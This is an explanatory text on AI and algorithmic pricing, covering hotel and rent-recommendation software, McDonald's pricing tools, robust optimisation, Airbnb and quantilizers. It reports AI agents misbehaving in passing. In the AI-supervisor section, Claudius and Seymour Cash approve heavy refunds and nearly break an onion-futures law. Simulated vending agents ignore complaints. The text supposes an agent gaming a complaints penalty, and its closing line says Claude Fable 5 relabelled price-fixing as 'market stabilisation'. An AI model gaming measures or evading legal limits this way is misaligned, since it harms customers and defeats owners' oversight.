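A manager can also override a recommendation by ignoring it. In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied nine mostly small, family-run hotels that bought pricing advice from the same company. The data contained almost 6 million daily records of recommended and actual room prices, covering about 14 months at each hotel. A manager could accept a set of recommendations with one click, but had to open another screen to type in a different price.

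The recommendation for a given room and date changed about once a week, while managers changed the price about once every 35 days. When they did change it, they copied the recommendation exactly 84 per cent of the time, or 95 per cent if the recommendation had moved by more than 10 per cent. These figures come from the one-third of records in which the price started out equal to the recommendation. Across all the records, the two copying rates were 67 and 86 per cent.

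These managers seem to have examined large price changes less closely than small ones, the opposite of what a careful reviewer would normally do. Garcia and colleagues suggest that a busy manager attends to prices only when a large change makes it worthwhile, and then takes the quickest option. Large changes may also have been right more often, for example because a festival was coming to town. This can't be tested directly because the records don't include the price that would have been best.

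Garcia and colleagues mention that some pricing companies let the software make changes within a set range and require human approval for changes outside it. This reduces the workload, but at hotels like these, managers would mostly review recommendations for large changes, which were the ones they were most likely to copy.

Asking managers for approval may even make the recommendations worse. The advice company advertises its customers' higher revenues, so it benefits when managers act. Garcia and colleagues estimate that its software exaggerated price changes by about 20 per cent to get managers to respond, with estimates for individual hotels ranging from 5 to 50 per cent. If the best price rose from €100 to €110, the software would recommend €112. They could not inspect the software, so they inferred the exaggeration, partly from the prices that managers typed in themselves, which moved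 by only 0.72 per cent for every 1 per cent change in the recommendation.

Garcia and colleagues also estimated with their model that the managers reduced the losses from wrong prices by only 1 to 2 per cent, compared with never changing a price, and that letting the software set every price would have reduced them by 4 to 36 per cent, depending on the hotel. Most of the difference would have come from the software updating prices more often. They think that Airbnb hosts face similar difficulties, and cite Huang (2022), which argues that changing prices takes hosts considerable effort.

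These are simulations, and no hotel in the study handed over control of its prices. They also measure average losses under ordinary recommendations. A hotel might keep a manager in charge to stop the rare absurd recommendation, and the study does not test whether managers would notice it.

### RealPage and automatic approval

Software can also be designed to make approving a recommendation easier than rejecting it. RealPage, a Texas company, sells YieldStar and other programs that recommend apartment rents. The US government sued it in 2024, alleging that competing landlords shared confidential data through its software and aligned their rents. The case was partly about how landlords could reject a recommendation.

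The government alleged that a property manager could accept many of RealPage's rent recommendations at once but had to reject them individually, with a written reason for each. If one of RealPage's advisers disagreed with a rejection, the dispute went to the property manager's superior. An optional setting accepted recommendations automatically as long as they changed the rent by no more than 3 per cent a day and 8 per cent a week, unless the landlord chose other limits. As with any limit on the size of changes, small increases can add up, and with this setting they can do so without anyone approving them.

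By the government's figures, landlords accepted only 40 to 50 per cent of recommended rents for new leases, counting rents within 1 per cent of the recommendation as accepted. But more than 85 per cent of rents were within 5 per cent of the recommendation. Property managers might have reached similar rents on their own, or they might have started from the recommendation and adjusted it slightly. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers think independently. If the recommended rent for an apartment worth $2,000 is $4,000 and the manager sets it at $3,800, that still counts as an override.

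The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) also describes an allegation that RealPage's programs contained rules, called guardrails, that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up. Under the proposed settlement of November 2025, RealPage may not obstruct landlords who want to reject a recommendation. Each landlord must choose its own limits for automatic acceptance, and any limits on increases and decreases must be symmetrical. Without symmetry, a system could approve increases automatically and send decreases to a person for review, which would push rents up even if the recommendations were right on average.

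According to ProPublica, RealPage did not admit wrongdoing or pay a penalty, and said it had already made or planned the changes to its software. The government defended the deal in court the following May against criticism that it was inadequate (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*).

### McDonald's and its franchisees

Franchisees run about 95 per cent of McDonald's restaurants in the United States, according to WSFL's *McDonald's is rechecking its prices*. McDonald's software analyses millions of daily transactions and recommends a price for each item at each restaurant. Reuters' *At McDonald's, AI Decides Price Of Your Big Mac, Discounted Coffee* reported in September 2026 that the company sends franchisees these recommendations at least three times a year. Franchisees have plenty of time to review the prices between rounds, but there is a dispute over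 what happens to those who reject them.

Five restaurant owners told Reuters that McDonald's had pressured them to use the pricing tools, while one former franchisee said she had not felt compelled. A June company document shows that McDonald's keeps detailed records of departures from its recommendations. Since January, its standards have required franchisees to engage "constructively" with its approved pricing consultant and tools. In August, its chief executive told investors that "pricing non-compliance" comes up in some franchisee reviews. McDonald's also decides whether an owner may renew a franchise or open another restaurant.

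McDonald's told Reuters that its pricing portal was "a tool, not a mandate" and called the reporting speculative and uninformed. In a later rebuttal, summarised in Digital Trends' *McDonald's is accused of AI-driven pricing*, it said that AI neither sets nor changes menu prices and that franchisees don't have to accept the recommendations. This is consistent with what the owners said, since an owner can have the right to refuse and still worry about losing the franchise. Neither side has published figures on how often owners refuse and how many of those who do later fail to renew, which would show how free they are.

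Refusing a recommended price may also be the right decision for the owner. McDonald's earns most of its money from a percentage of restaurants' revenue, while franchisees pay the wages and other running costs, so the company has a reason to prefer lower prices than they do, like the marketplace that would suggest $7 for the mug. Some franchisees say the tool recommended large increases during and after the pandemic, but more recently its recommendations have been more restrained and have sometimes included price cuts, which has caused friction with owners. Even if every franchisee followed the tool, that would not show that its prices suited them.

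George Michell, a franchisee, claims in a lawsuit that in 2023 the tool suggested about $18 for a Big Mac meal at his restaurant beside a Connecticut turnpike. Reuters could not confirm this, and McDonald's disputes the lawsuit. The price caused outrage online, but Michell says in a court filing that it did not reduce the restaurant's sales. If that is true, $18 may not have been a price error, and it would have passed a forecast check. It mainly harmed the reputation of McDonald's restaurants elsewhere, a harm that a franchisee reviewing his own menu has little reason to consider.

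People can make some of these judgements in advance instead of reviewing each price. SMARTmania's *AI radí McDonald's, kolik chtít za burger* reports that McDonald's gives the software rules, one of which exempts ice cream and drinks from price increases in summer. Its sources are two former employees of the company that runs the system. Such a rule works without a reviewer, but somebody has to think of it before the problem arises.

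In early October, a federal lawsuit in Illinois accused McDonald's of price-fixing, alleging that its AI tool for recommending prices uses sales data that competing franchisees would not normally share. Durbin (2026) reports in *McDonald's sued over AI tool that recommends prices to US franchisees* that the lawsuit also blames the tool for higher menu prices. The court has not ruled on these claims.

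### An AI supervisor

If people are too slow, too obedient or too stubborn, a company might give the review to another AI agent. Anthropic and Andon Labs tried this in the second phase of their office shop, which had lost money in the first. Claudius, the agent running the shop, had been upgraded to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic described the results in December 2025.

Some of the changes were simple checks. Claudius could always see what it had paid for the goods in stock. When a customer asked for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic, and Anthropic counts requiring this research among the most effective changes. As the phase went on, weeks in which the shop lost money largely disappeared. But Anthropic had also improved the models, tools and instructions,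 and employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the checks.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a supervisor, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash set sales targets, announced a minimum margin of 50 per cent on every price, and required Claudius to ask for approval of financial decisions. After Seymour Cash started, Claudius gave about 80 per cent fewer discounts and half as many free items.

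Refunds, however, tripled and store credits doubled. A discount gives up part of the revenue from a sale, while a refund or store credit gives up all of it. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency toward customers but approved about eight times as many. An owner who tracked only discounts would have thought the supervisor was a success. Anthropic doesn't say how much money was involved, but suggests that the shop may have become profitable despite the supervisor.

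Anthropic attributes the supervisor's failings partly to both agents running on the same model. When an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Claudius and Seymour Cash were both ready to go ahead. Another employee then told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan.

A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. If an agent and its supervisor each miss 5 per cent of bad deals, one bad deal in 400 gets past both when their mistakes are independent, but one in 20 does when they miss the same deals.

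## Can the objective itself be changed so that extreme prices stop winning?

Bounds, sanity checks and reviewers all deal with a price after an agent has chosen it. An owner can also change how the agent scores prices, so that an extreme price no longer scores highest.

### Subtracting a margin for uncertainty

Suppose the mug shop's agent forecasts a weekly profit of $400 at $10, with a standard error of only $20 because the shop has charged that price for months. At $36, which the shop has never charged, the forecast is $600 with a standard error of $300. An agent that maximises the forecast picks $36. If it first subtracts one standard error from each forecast, $10 scores $380 and $36 scores $300, so it picks $10. Subtracting more than about 0.71 standard errors is enough to change the choice.

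If the forecast for $36 was right, this caution costs the shop $200 a week. Taken at face value, the two forecasts imply about a three-in-four chance that $36 earns more. They are open to doubt because the forecast for whichever untested price looks best tends to be too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives a limit on how much profit the owner can lose by using this method instead of charging the truly best price. Suppose the margin for each price is wide enough to contain the true profit. The chosen price then earns at least its own reduced score, which is at least as high as the best price's reduced score. The best price's reduced score, in turn, is below its true profit by at most twice its margin, so the owner loses at most that amount. If $10 is the best price, its $20 margin limits the loss to $40 a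 week, however wrong the forecasts for other prices are. If $36 is the best price, the limit is $600, which is no protection. The method therefore suits a shop whose best price is close to prices it has already charged.

The margin covers only errors the agent can measure. A demand model fitted to data from ten Decembers would have a small standard error and would still lead the agent to charge $63 for a mug. *Causality and Robust Optimization* proposes choosing the model's inputs so that confounding produces a wide margin instead of a hidden bias. This helps only if the agent avoids prices with wide margins.

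Another way to use uncertainty can give the agent a wider price range when its forecasts are least reliable. One method in *Estimating profitable price bounds for prescriptive price optimization* refits the demand model to 100 random resamples of the sales records, finds the best price each time, and uses the spread of those prices to set a floor and ceiling. Poor forecasts make the resampled prices differ more, which widens the range. A second method chooses the range that earns the most on sales data kept out of the fitting, and it narrowed the range when forecasts were poor. In simulations with five products, both methods mostly kept revenue high within a narrower range. But with ten products, noisy demand and only 300 observations, staying within the usual range of past prices worked better than either method.

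### Planning for the worst case

Robust price optimisation starts from a range of possible elasticities and picks the price with the highest worst-case profit. Suppose the shop knows it sells 100 mugs at $10 and believes the elasticity is between 1.2 and 3.8. Above $10, the worst case is 3.8, because sensitive customers leave, and below $10 it is 1.2, because a discount attracts few extra buyers. The agent stays at $10 because the shop makes $400 there whatever the elasticity is, and every other price has a lower worst-case profit.

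The agent moves the price away from $10 only if the whole range of possible elasticities is on one side of 2.5, the elasticity at which $10 is the best price. With a range from 1.2 to 2, it would charge $12, the best price for an elasticity of 2. If the true elasticity were 1.2, the shop would make $482 a week when it could have made $645 by charging $36.

Robust optimisation is closely related to subtracting a margin. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) proves that when the range is small, robust optimisation trades some expected reward for lower variance.

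A less cautious version judges each price by what it earns as a share of what a fully informed seller could have made. *Robust Competitive Ratio for Deterministic Monopoly Pricing* (2025) takes this approach to revenue. For a mug with an elasticity between 1.5 and 2.5, the ordinary worst-case method charges $10, which earns only 80 per cent of the best profit if the elasticity is 1.5. A price of $12.40 earns at least 93 per cent anywhere in the range. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) lets the seller choose how much revenue to require when a forecast is right, then finds the best guarantee for when it is wrong.

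All of these methods depend on the range. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) notes that it is often unclear how wide to make the range, and that the chosen prices may do badly if the truth lies outside it. It proposes aiming for a good-enough result instead of the best worst case. Results also depend on the kind of demand the seller faces. *Learning from Historical Transactions* (2026) simulated a supplier with few past sales to learn from, whose retailer might not charge the price the supplier expected. Allowing for small deviations raised profit by 2.6 to 36.5 percentage points across six kinds of demand. With the largest deviations, the advantage was usually much smaller, and in one case disappeared.

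A shop with many products can be too cautious if it assumes that every demand forecast will fail at once. *A Certifying MCKP Framework for Γ-Robust Discrete Pricing* (Shao, 2026) limits how many are assumed to fail. Suppose a shop with ten products expects to beat its overall margin target by $300, and an error in any one forecast could cost it up to $100. If all ten forecasts fail by that much, it misses the target by $700. If it plans for at most three failures, the same prices just meet the target. Each price must also stay within a set percentage of a reference price. Within these limits the agent still maximises forecast revenue, so it can still choose a price because demand was overestimated, and only the limit around the reference price keeps that price from being extreme.

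A range of elasticities does not account for uncertainty about the shape of the demand curve. Gerrits and Akkerman (2026), in *Why Customer Choice Models Matter*, simulated a grocer that charges different fees for different delivery times. They calculated the best fees under one model of how customers choose, then tested those fees on simulated customers who followed another. Among four similar models, picking the wrong one reduced profit by at most 4 per cent. But when customers always took their favourite option, the fees from five standard models earned only 45 to 48 per cent of the possible profit.

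Gerrits and Akkerman recommend testing prices against several plausible models and choosing ones that do well across them. After the mug shop's unlucky sale week, with 112 sales at $9, the recommended price was $85 using the constant-elasticity curve, but it is about $12 using a straight line fitted to the same sales. The price with the highest average forecast across the two curves is about $13.40.

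However, no single cautious price works in every conceivable market. *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2026) constructs two markets in which the amounts customers would pay have the same average, spread and higher moments. Any fixed price earns only a tiny share of the possible revenue in at least one of them. A seller who tosses a coin to choose between the two markets' best prices would earn, on average, at least half the possible revenue in either market. These markets are mathematical constructions, and they are less of a concern for a shop that can test prices.

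### Telling the agent what to believe

An owner can also limit which elasticities the agent may use. Under the constant-elasticity formula, keeping the estimate between 1.5 and 4 keeps the price of a $6 mug between $8 and $18. If the cost doubles, the allowed prices double too, whereas a fixed ceiling would stay the same. The drawback is that a mistyped cost also changes the allowed prices.

A softer method moves the estimate towards the owner's belief, as Smith and Winkler do with profit forecasts. Suppose the owner expects an elasticity of about 2.5, give or take 0.5, and the unlucky sale week gives an estimate of 1.08 with a standard error of 1.3. Combining the two gives about 2.3, so the agent charges about $10.60 instead of $85.

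At the airport shop, the same belief is wrong because the true elasticity is 1.5. Even after ten weeks of sales at $9 and ten at $10 that indicate the true elasticity, the agent would charge less than $13, when the best price is $18. But that mistake costs the airport shop only about 6 per cent of its possible profit, whereas the $85 price would cost the ordinary shop nearly all of its profit.

### Airbnb's suggestions

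Airbnb, the home-rental site, suggests nightly prices to its hosts, who can ignore them or have the software apply them automatically within a minimum and maximum they set. Ye and colleagues (2018) explain in *Customized regression model for Airbnb dynamic pricing* that the company first tried to maximise revenue directly. One model estimated the probability that a guest would book a given home on a given night. Varying the price in that model produced a demand curve, and the software suggested the price with the highest expected revenue. In live tests, the suggested prices often failed to maximise hosts' revenue.

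The demand curve wasn't accurate enough for one home on one night. No two homes are alike, and demand changes with the season and as the date approaches. Airbnb could not easily experiment with prices, because hosts had the final say. *Understanding Guest Preferences and Optimizing* (2024), a later Airbnb paper, adds that bookings can be infrequent, which gives hosts little feedback on whether their prices are right.

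Ye and colleagues replaced revenue with a different objective, based on what each past night reveals about its price. If a guest booked at a price *P*, the best price was probably at least *P*, though not much higher. If nobody booked, it was probably at most *P*, though not much lower. This gives a range from *L* to *U* for each night. A suggestion *f* inside the range has no penalty, and one outside it has a penalty equal to its distance from the range:

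penalty = max(0, L − f) + max(0, f − U)

For a booked night, *L* is *P* and *U* is *P* times a constant above 1. For an unbooked night, *U* is *P* and *L* is *P* times a constant between 0 and 1. The table uses a night that the host listed at $100, with constants of 1.2 and 0.8 chosen for illustration.

| Suggested price | Penalty if a guest booked | Penalty if nobody booked |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 50 | 30 |
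| $90 | 10 | 0 |
| $110 | 0 | 10 |
| $1,000 | 880 | 900 |

Under the new objective, a $1,000 suggestion scores very badly whether or not the night was booked. Under the old one, it would have beaten $100 if the model had estimated that a booking at $1,000 was even a ninth as likely as one at $100. The new software still uses the estimated booking probability, but only to help decide how far to move the host's own price up or down, so its suggestions depend on that price. If a host lists a $100 home at $300, the software has to lower the price in stages, because the range for an unbooked night starts at $240.

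Ye and colleagues checked the suggested prices against past nights in two ways. For unbooked nights, they counted how often the suggestion was below the listed price. A model could score perfectly on this measure by always suggesting a price of zero, so for booked nights they also measured the median percentage by which the suggestions fell below what the guest had paid. The new method did better than revenue maximisation on both measures, except on the second measure in one dataset. Ye and colleagues also report "significant gains" in bookings and booking value for hosts who adopted the suggestions. Hosts chose whether to adopt them, so the gains may partly reflect differences between the hosts who did and those who didn't.

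The median can hide an occasional absurd price. If five suggestions fall short by 14, 6, 5, 0 and 0 per cent, the median is 5. If the worst one falls short by 90 per cent instead, the median is still 5, although the training penalty would reflect the difference.

Ye and colleagues say they may return to maximising revenue if their demand curves improve.

### Drawing from the best tenth of past prices

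A quantilizer starts from a collection of prices that the owner trusts, rather than from one host's price as Airbnb's software does. Jessica Taylor devised the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

Suppose the mug shop's managers have set 1,000 prices. The agent ranks them by forecast profit, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random. With *q* = 0.1, it picks from the best 100. With *q* = 1, it picks from all 1,000 and so copies the managers. As *q* shrinks, it gets closer to always picking the price with the highest forecast.

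The quantilizer can't charge $126 if no manager ever did. But suppose one of the 1,000 prices in the managers' records would cause a scandal costing $5,000, which the profit forecast leaves out. A price drawn at random from those records has an expected harm of $5. If the scandalous price has the highest forecast, a maximiser charges it every time and causes $5,000 of harm each time. The quantilizer charges it one time in 100, so its expected harm is $50, ten times that of a random draw from the records.

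Ten times is also the worst possible result with q = 0.1. Let D(a) be the probability of drawing price *a* from the trusted collection, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. If the price misses the cut, Q(a) is zero. If it makes the cut, the agent chooses from a group that makes up only a fraction *q* of the collection, so the price's probability rises from D(a) to D(a)/q. (A price that straddles the cut gets something in between.) If h(a) is the harm from charging *a*, and is never negative, then

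expected harm = Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ Σ D(a) × h(a) / q

The right-hand side is 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted prices. The bound holds even if nobody knows which prices are harmful or why. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares choosing a price this way to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains a single rotten one.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when the guarantee fails. The guarantee requires that the forecast leave out only harms, or that any benefits it leaves out be limited in size. Suppose half of the managers' prices gained the shop $100 of goodwill and the other half lost it $100. The average harm is zero, so a limit of ten times the average is also zero. But the best tenth by forecast profit could consist entirely of prices that lose goodwill, for an expected harm of $100. Carey proves that if the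 hidden benefits and harms can be of any size, only copying the trusted collection has a guarantee.

The past prices also have to be safe in today's conditions. Charging $20 for a snow shovel may have offended nobody in October but could cause outrage after a snowstorm. And if the mug's cost has risen from $6 to $11, most of its old prices would now lose money.

Another weakness, which MIRI also mentions, is that the guarantee covers each choice separately and not a sequence of choices. Suppose managers raised the mug's price by 5 per cent on one day in ten, and the forecast always favours an increase. An agent that picks each day from the best tenth of the managers' daily changes will raise the price every day. In 30 days the price more than quadruples, although the managers would almost never have made five increases in a row. Treating a whole month of prices as one choice would fix this,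 but few shops have hundreds of past months to draw from.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks unrelated to pricing, involving a car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a misleading score. The maximisers earned high scores but did badly at the real tasks, and the quantilizers did better than them at all three. However, a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of people only in the hopping task, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

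*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that limiting optimisation in this way is worth the loss of performance in advanced AI. In a shop, the loss depends on what the managers used to charge. If the mug shop's managers always charged between $9 and $11, the quantilizer costs the shop at most $25 a week on the straight-line demand curve. But a quantilizer at the airport shop will never find the $18 price if the managers there never charged more than $12.

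### Testing prices on purpose

Caution can limit the damage from a poor demand estimate, but price experiments can improve the estimate itself. An agent that is free to experiment may therefore add a margin for uncertainty instead of subtracting one. *Transfer Learning for Contextual Joint Assortment-Pricing under Cross-Market Heterogeneity* (2026) adds a margin to encourage its program to try poorly understood options, and assumes that customers have at least some minimum sensitivity to price. With one standard error added, the $36 mug scores $900 and the shop tries it. If the true elasticity is 2.5, the shop sells about four mugs that week, makes $278 less than usual, and learns that the forecast was wrong.

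Smaller tests do less harm, and randomizing their timing corrects for confounding. When the shop charged $11 only in December, the higher price seemed to lose it just 10 per cent of its sales. Suppose it instead tosses a coin each week to choose between $10 and $11, so that both prices get some December weeks. In December the shop sells 120 mugs at $10 and 90 at $11, and in ordinary weeks 100 and 75. In both periods, the extra dollar loses it a quarter of its sales.

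The table shows what such tests cost on the straight-line demand curve if the shop alternates between two prices until the standard error of its elasticity estimate falls to 0.2.

| Test prices | Profit lost per week | Time needed | Total profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.50 and $10.50 | $6 | about 2 years | about $650 |
| $9 and $11 | $25 | about 6 months | about $650 |
| $8 and $12 | $100 | about 2 months | about $800 |

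So small changes cost almost as much in total as large ones, and they spread that cost over a longer time, during which demand may change. A larger change can be worth more to a seller who knows very little. *Fast Revenue Maximization* (2024) considers a seller who has sold at only one price, $10, when customers might pay anything up to $100. That seller can guarantee at least 30 per cent of the best possible revenue in nearly all cases, and testing one well-chosen second price raises this guarantee to more than 50 per cent.

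A shop can combine its old records with new price tests, even when the records are biased. *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2025) presents a method that learns faster than it would from tests alone when the bias is small, and still learns when the bias is large.

Experiments don't help much if the agent's model cannot fit the results. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes a seller who underestimates customers' sensitivity to price and is unsure only about the overall level of demand. Suppose the mug shop's agent assumes that each extra dollar loses 15 sales, when it really loses 25. The agent considers two demand lines, a lower one for which the best price is $10 and a higher one for which it is $12. At $12 the shop sells 50 mugs, which is closer to the lower line's prediction of 30 than to the higher line's 90,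 so the agent switches to the lower line and charges $10. At that price the shop sells 100, which is closer to the higher line's prediction of 120 than to the lower line's 60, so the agent switches back, and the price can keep cycling forever.

In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), several competing sellers start by charging random prices. Each then sets its prices using a fitted demand curve that leaves out its rivals' prices. Even with the random start, their prices can end up above the competitive level.

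Customers may object to the price experiments themselves. If a shopper pays $11 for a mug while a neighbour pays $9, the shop cannot justify the difference by a higher cost. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (2023) notes that companies prefer not to randomise prices across customers, on the principle that everyone should get the same price for the same product. But *Learning Choice Model Trees for Feature-Based Multi-Product Pricing* (2026) describes an airline test from December 2025 to May 2026 that randomly chose a pricing method at each login, so a passenger who logged in twice could see two prices for the same seat.

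A shop could randomise across products instead, by lowering the price of red mugs but not blue ones. But some buyers will switch from blue to red, so the test exaggerates what the shop would gain by cutting both prices. Changing all mug prices from week to week avoids that, but regular shoppers may work out the pattern. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (2024) points out that they can follow price histories with trackers such as Keepa. If they wait for a cheap week, they look more sensitive to price than they would be if the price changed for good.

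A field trial at Alibaba suggests that careful learning can raise revenue. In *Context-Based Dynamic Pricing with Online Clustering* (2019), a program grouped products with similar demand, learned from each group's sales, and changed each product's price at most once a day. Over 30 days, average revenue per customer was 10.14 per cent higher than in the previous month in the test group and 4.39 per cent higher in the control group. The test group had the larger increase on 26 of the 30 days. Relative to the control group, the program raised revenue by about 5.5 per cent, mainly by attracting more buyers. These figures are for revenue, so profit may have risen less or even fallen, as the mug shop's profit would if it cut its price to $7.

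### Adding what was left out

Better demand estimates don't stop an agent from choosing a profitable price that the owner would reject. The obvious remedy is to add the other things the owner cares about, such as keeping regular customers, to the objective. After the snowstorm, the hardware store earns $40 more on its 40 shovels for each dollar it adds to the price, up to a price of $20. Suppose each added dollar also drives away one regular customer. The agent charges the usual $15 if a regular is counted as worth $41 in the objective, but $20 if a regular is counted as worth $39.

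The owner therefore needs fairly accurate estimates of what a regular customer is worth and how many will leave. The store has little data on either, since it rarely raises prices in a storm and the losses appear months later. The optimizer's curse also applies to the new forecast, because the agent tends to choose prices at which it has underestimated the number of lost customers.

Owners can use faster measures, such as complaints, but these are imperfect too. An agent penalised for complaints may charge fair prices, but it may instead overcharge tourists, who rarely complain, or make complaining harder if it handles customer service. Several of the simulated vending businesses already ignored complaints to save time. *Embedded Agency* describes four ways that pursuing a measure can stop it from reflecting the real goal, and argues that they tend to appear one after another as optimisation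 gets stronger. So a complaints penalty that works for software that only sets prices could fail for an agent that also answers customers' emails.

Tracking several measures can still reveal a problem that would be missed with only one. In *Price Optimization in Fashion E-commerce* (2020), an online fashion retailer showed one group of users its usual prices and another group a model's prices. The model's prices raised revenue by about 1 per cent overall and gross margin by 0.81 per cent. In women's Western-style clothing, however, revenue rose sharply, more than in any other category, while gross margin fell.

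An owner can also make a value, such as fairness, a limit that no amount of profit can outweigh. *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025) builds fairness into the pricing policy and simulates a seller who wrongly assumes that the demand curve is a straight line. The policy lost more than with a correct model but still clearly outperformed the benchmark.

Legal rules work better as outright bans on what an agent may do than as penalties in its objective. If the objective subtracts $1 million for price-fixing, the agent still comes out ahead by joining a cartel that would earn it $1.1 million. A ban applies however large the profit, but somebody has to define what it covers. A ban based only on the usual words would have missed Claude Fable 5's idea of calling price-fixing "market stabilisation".
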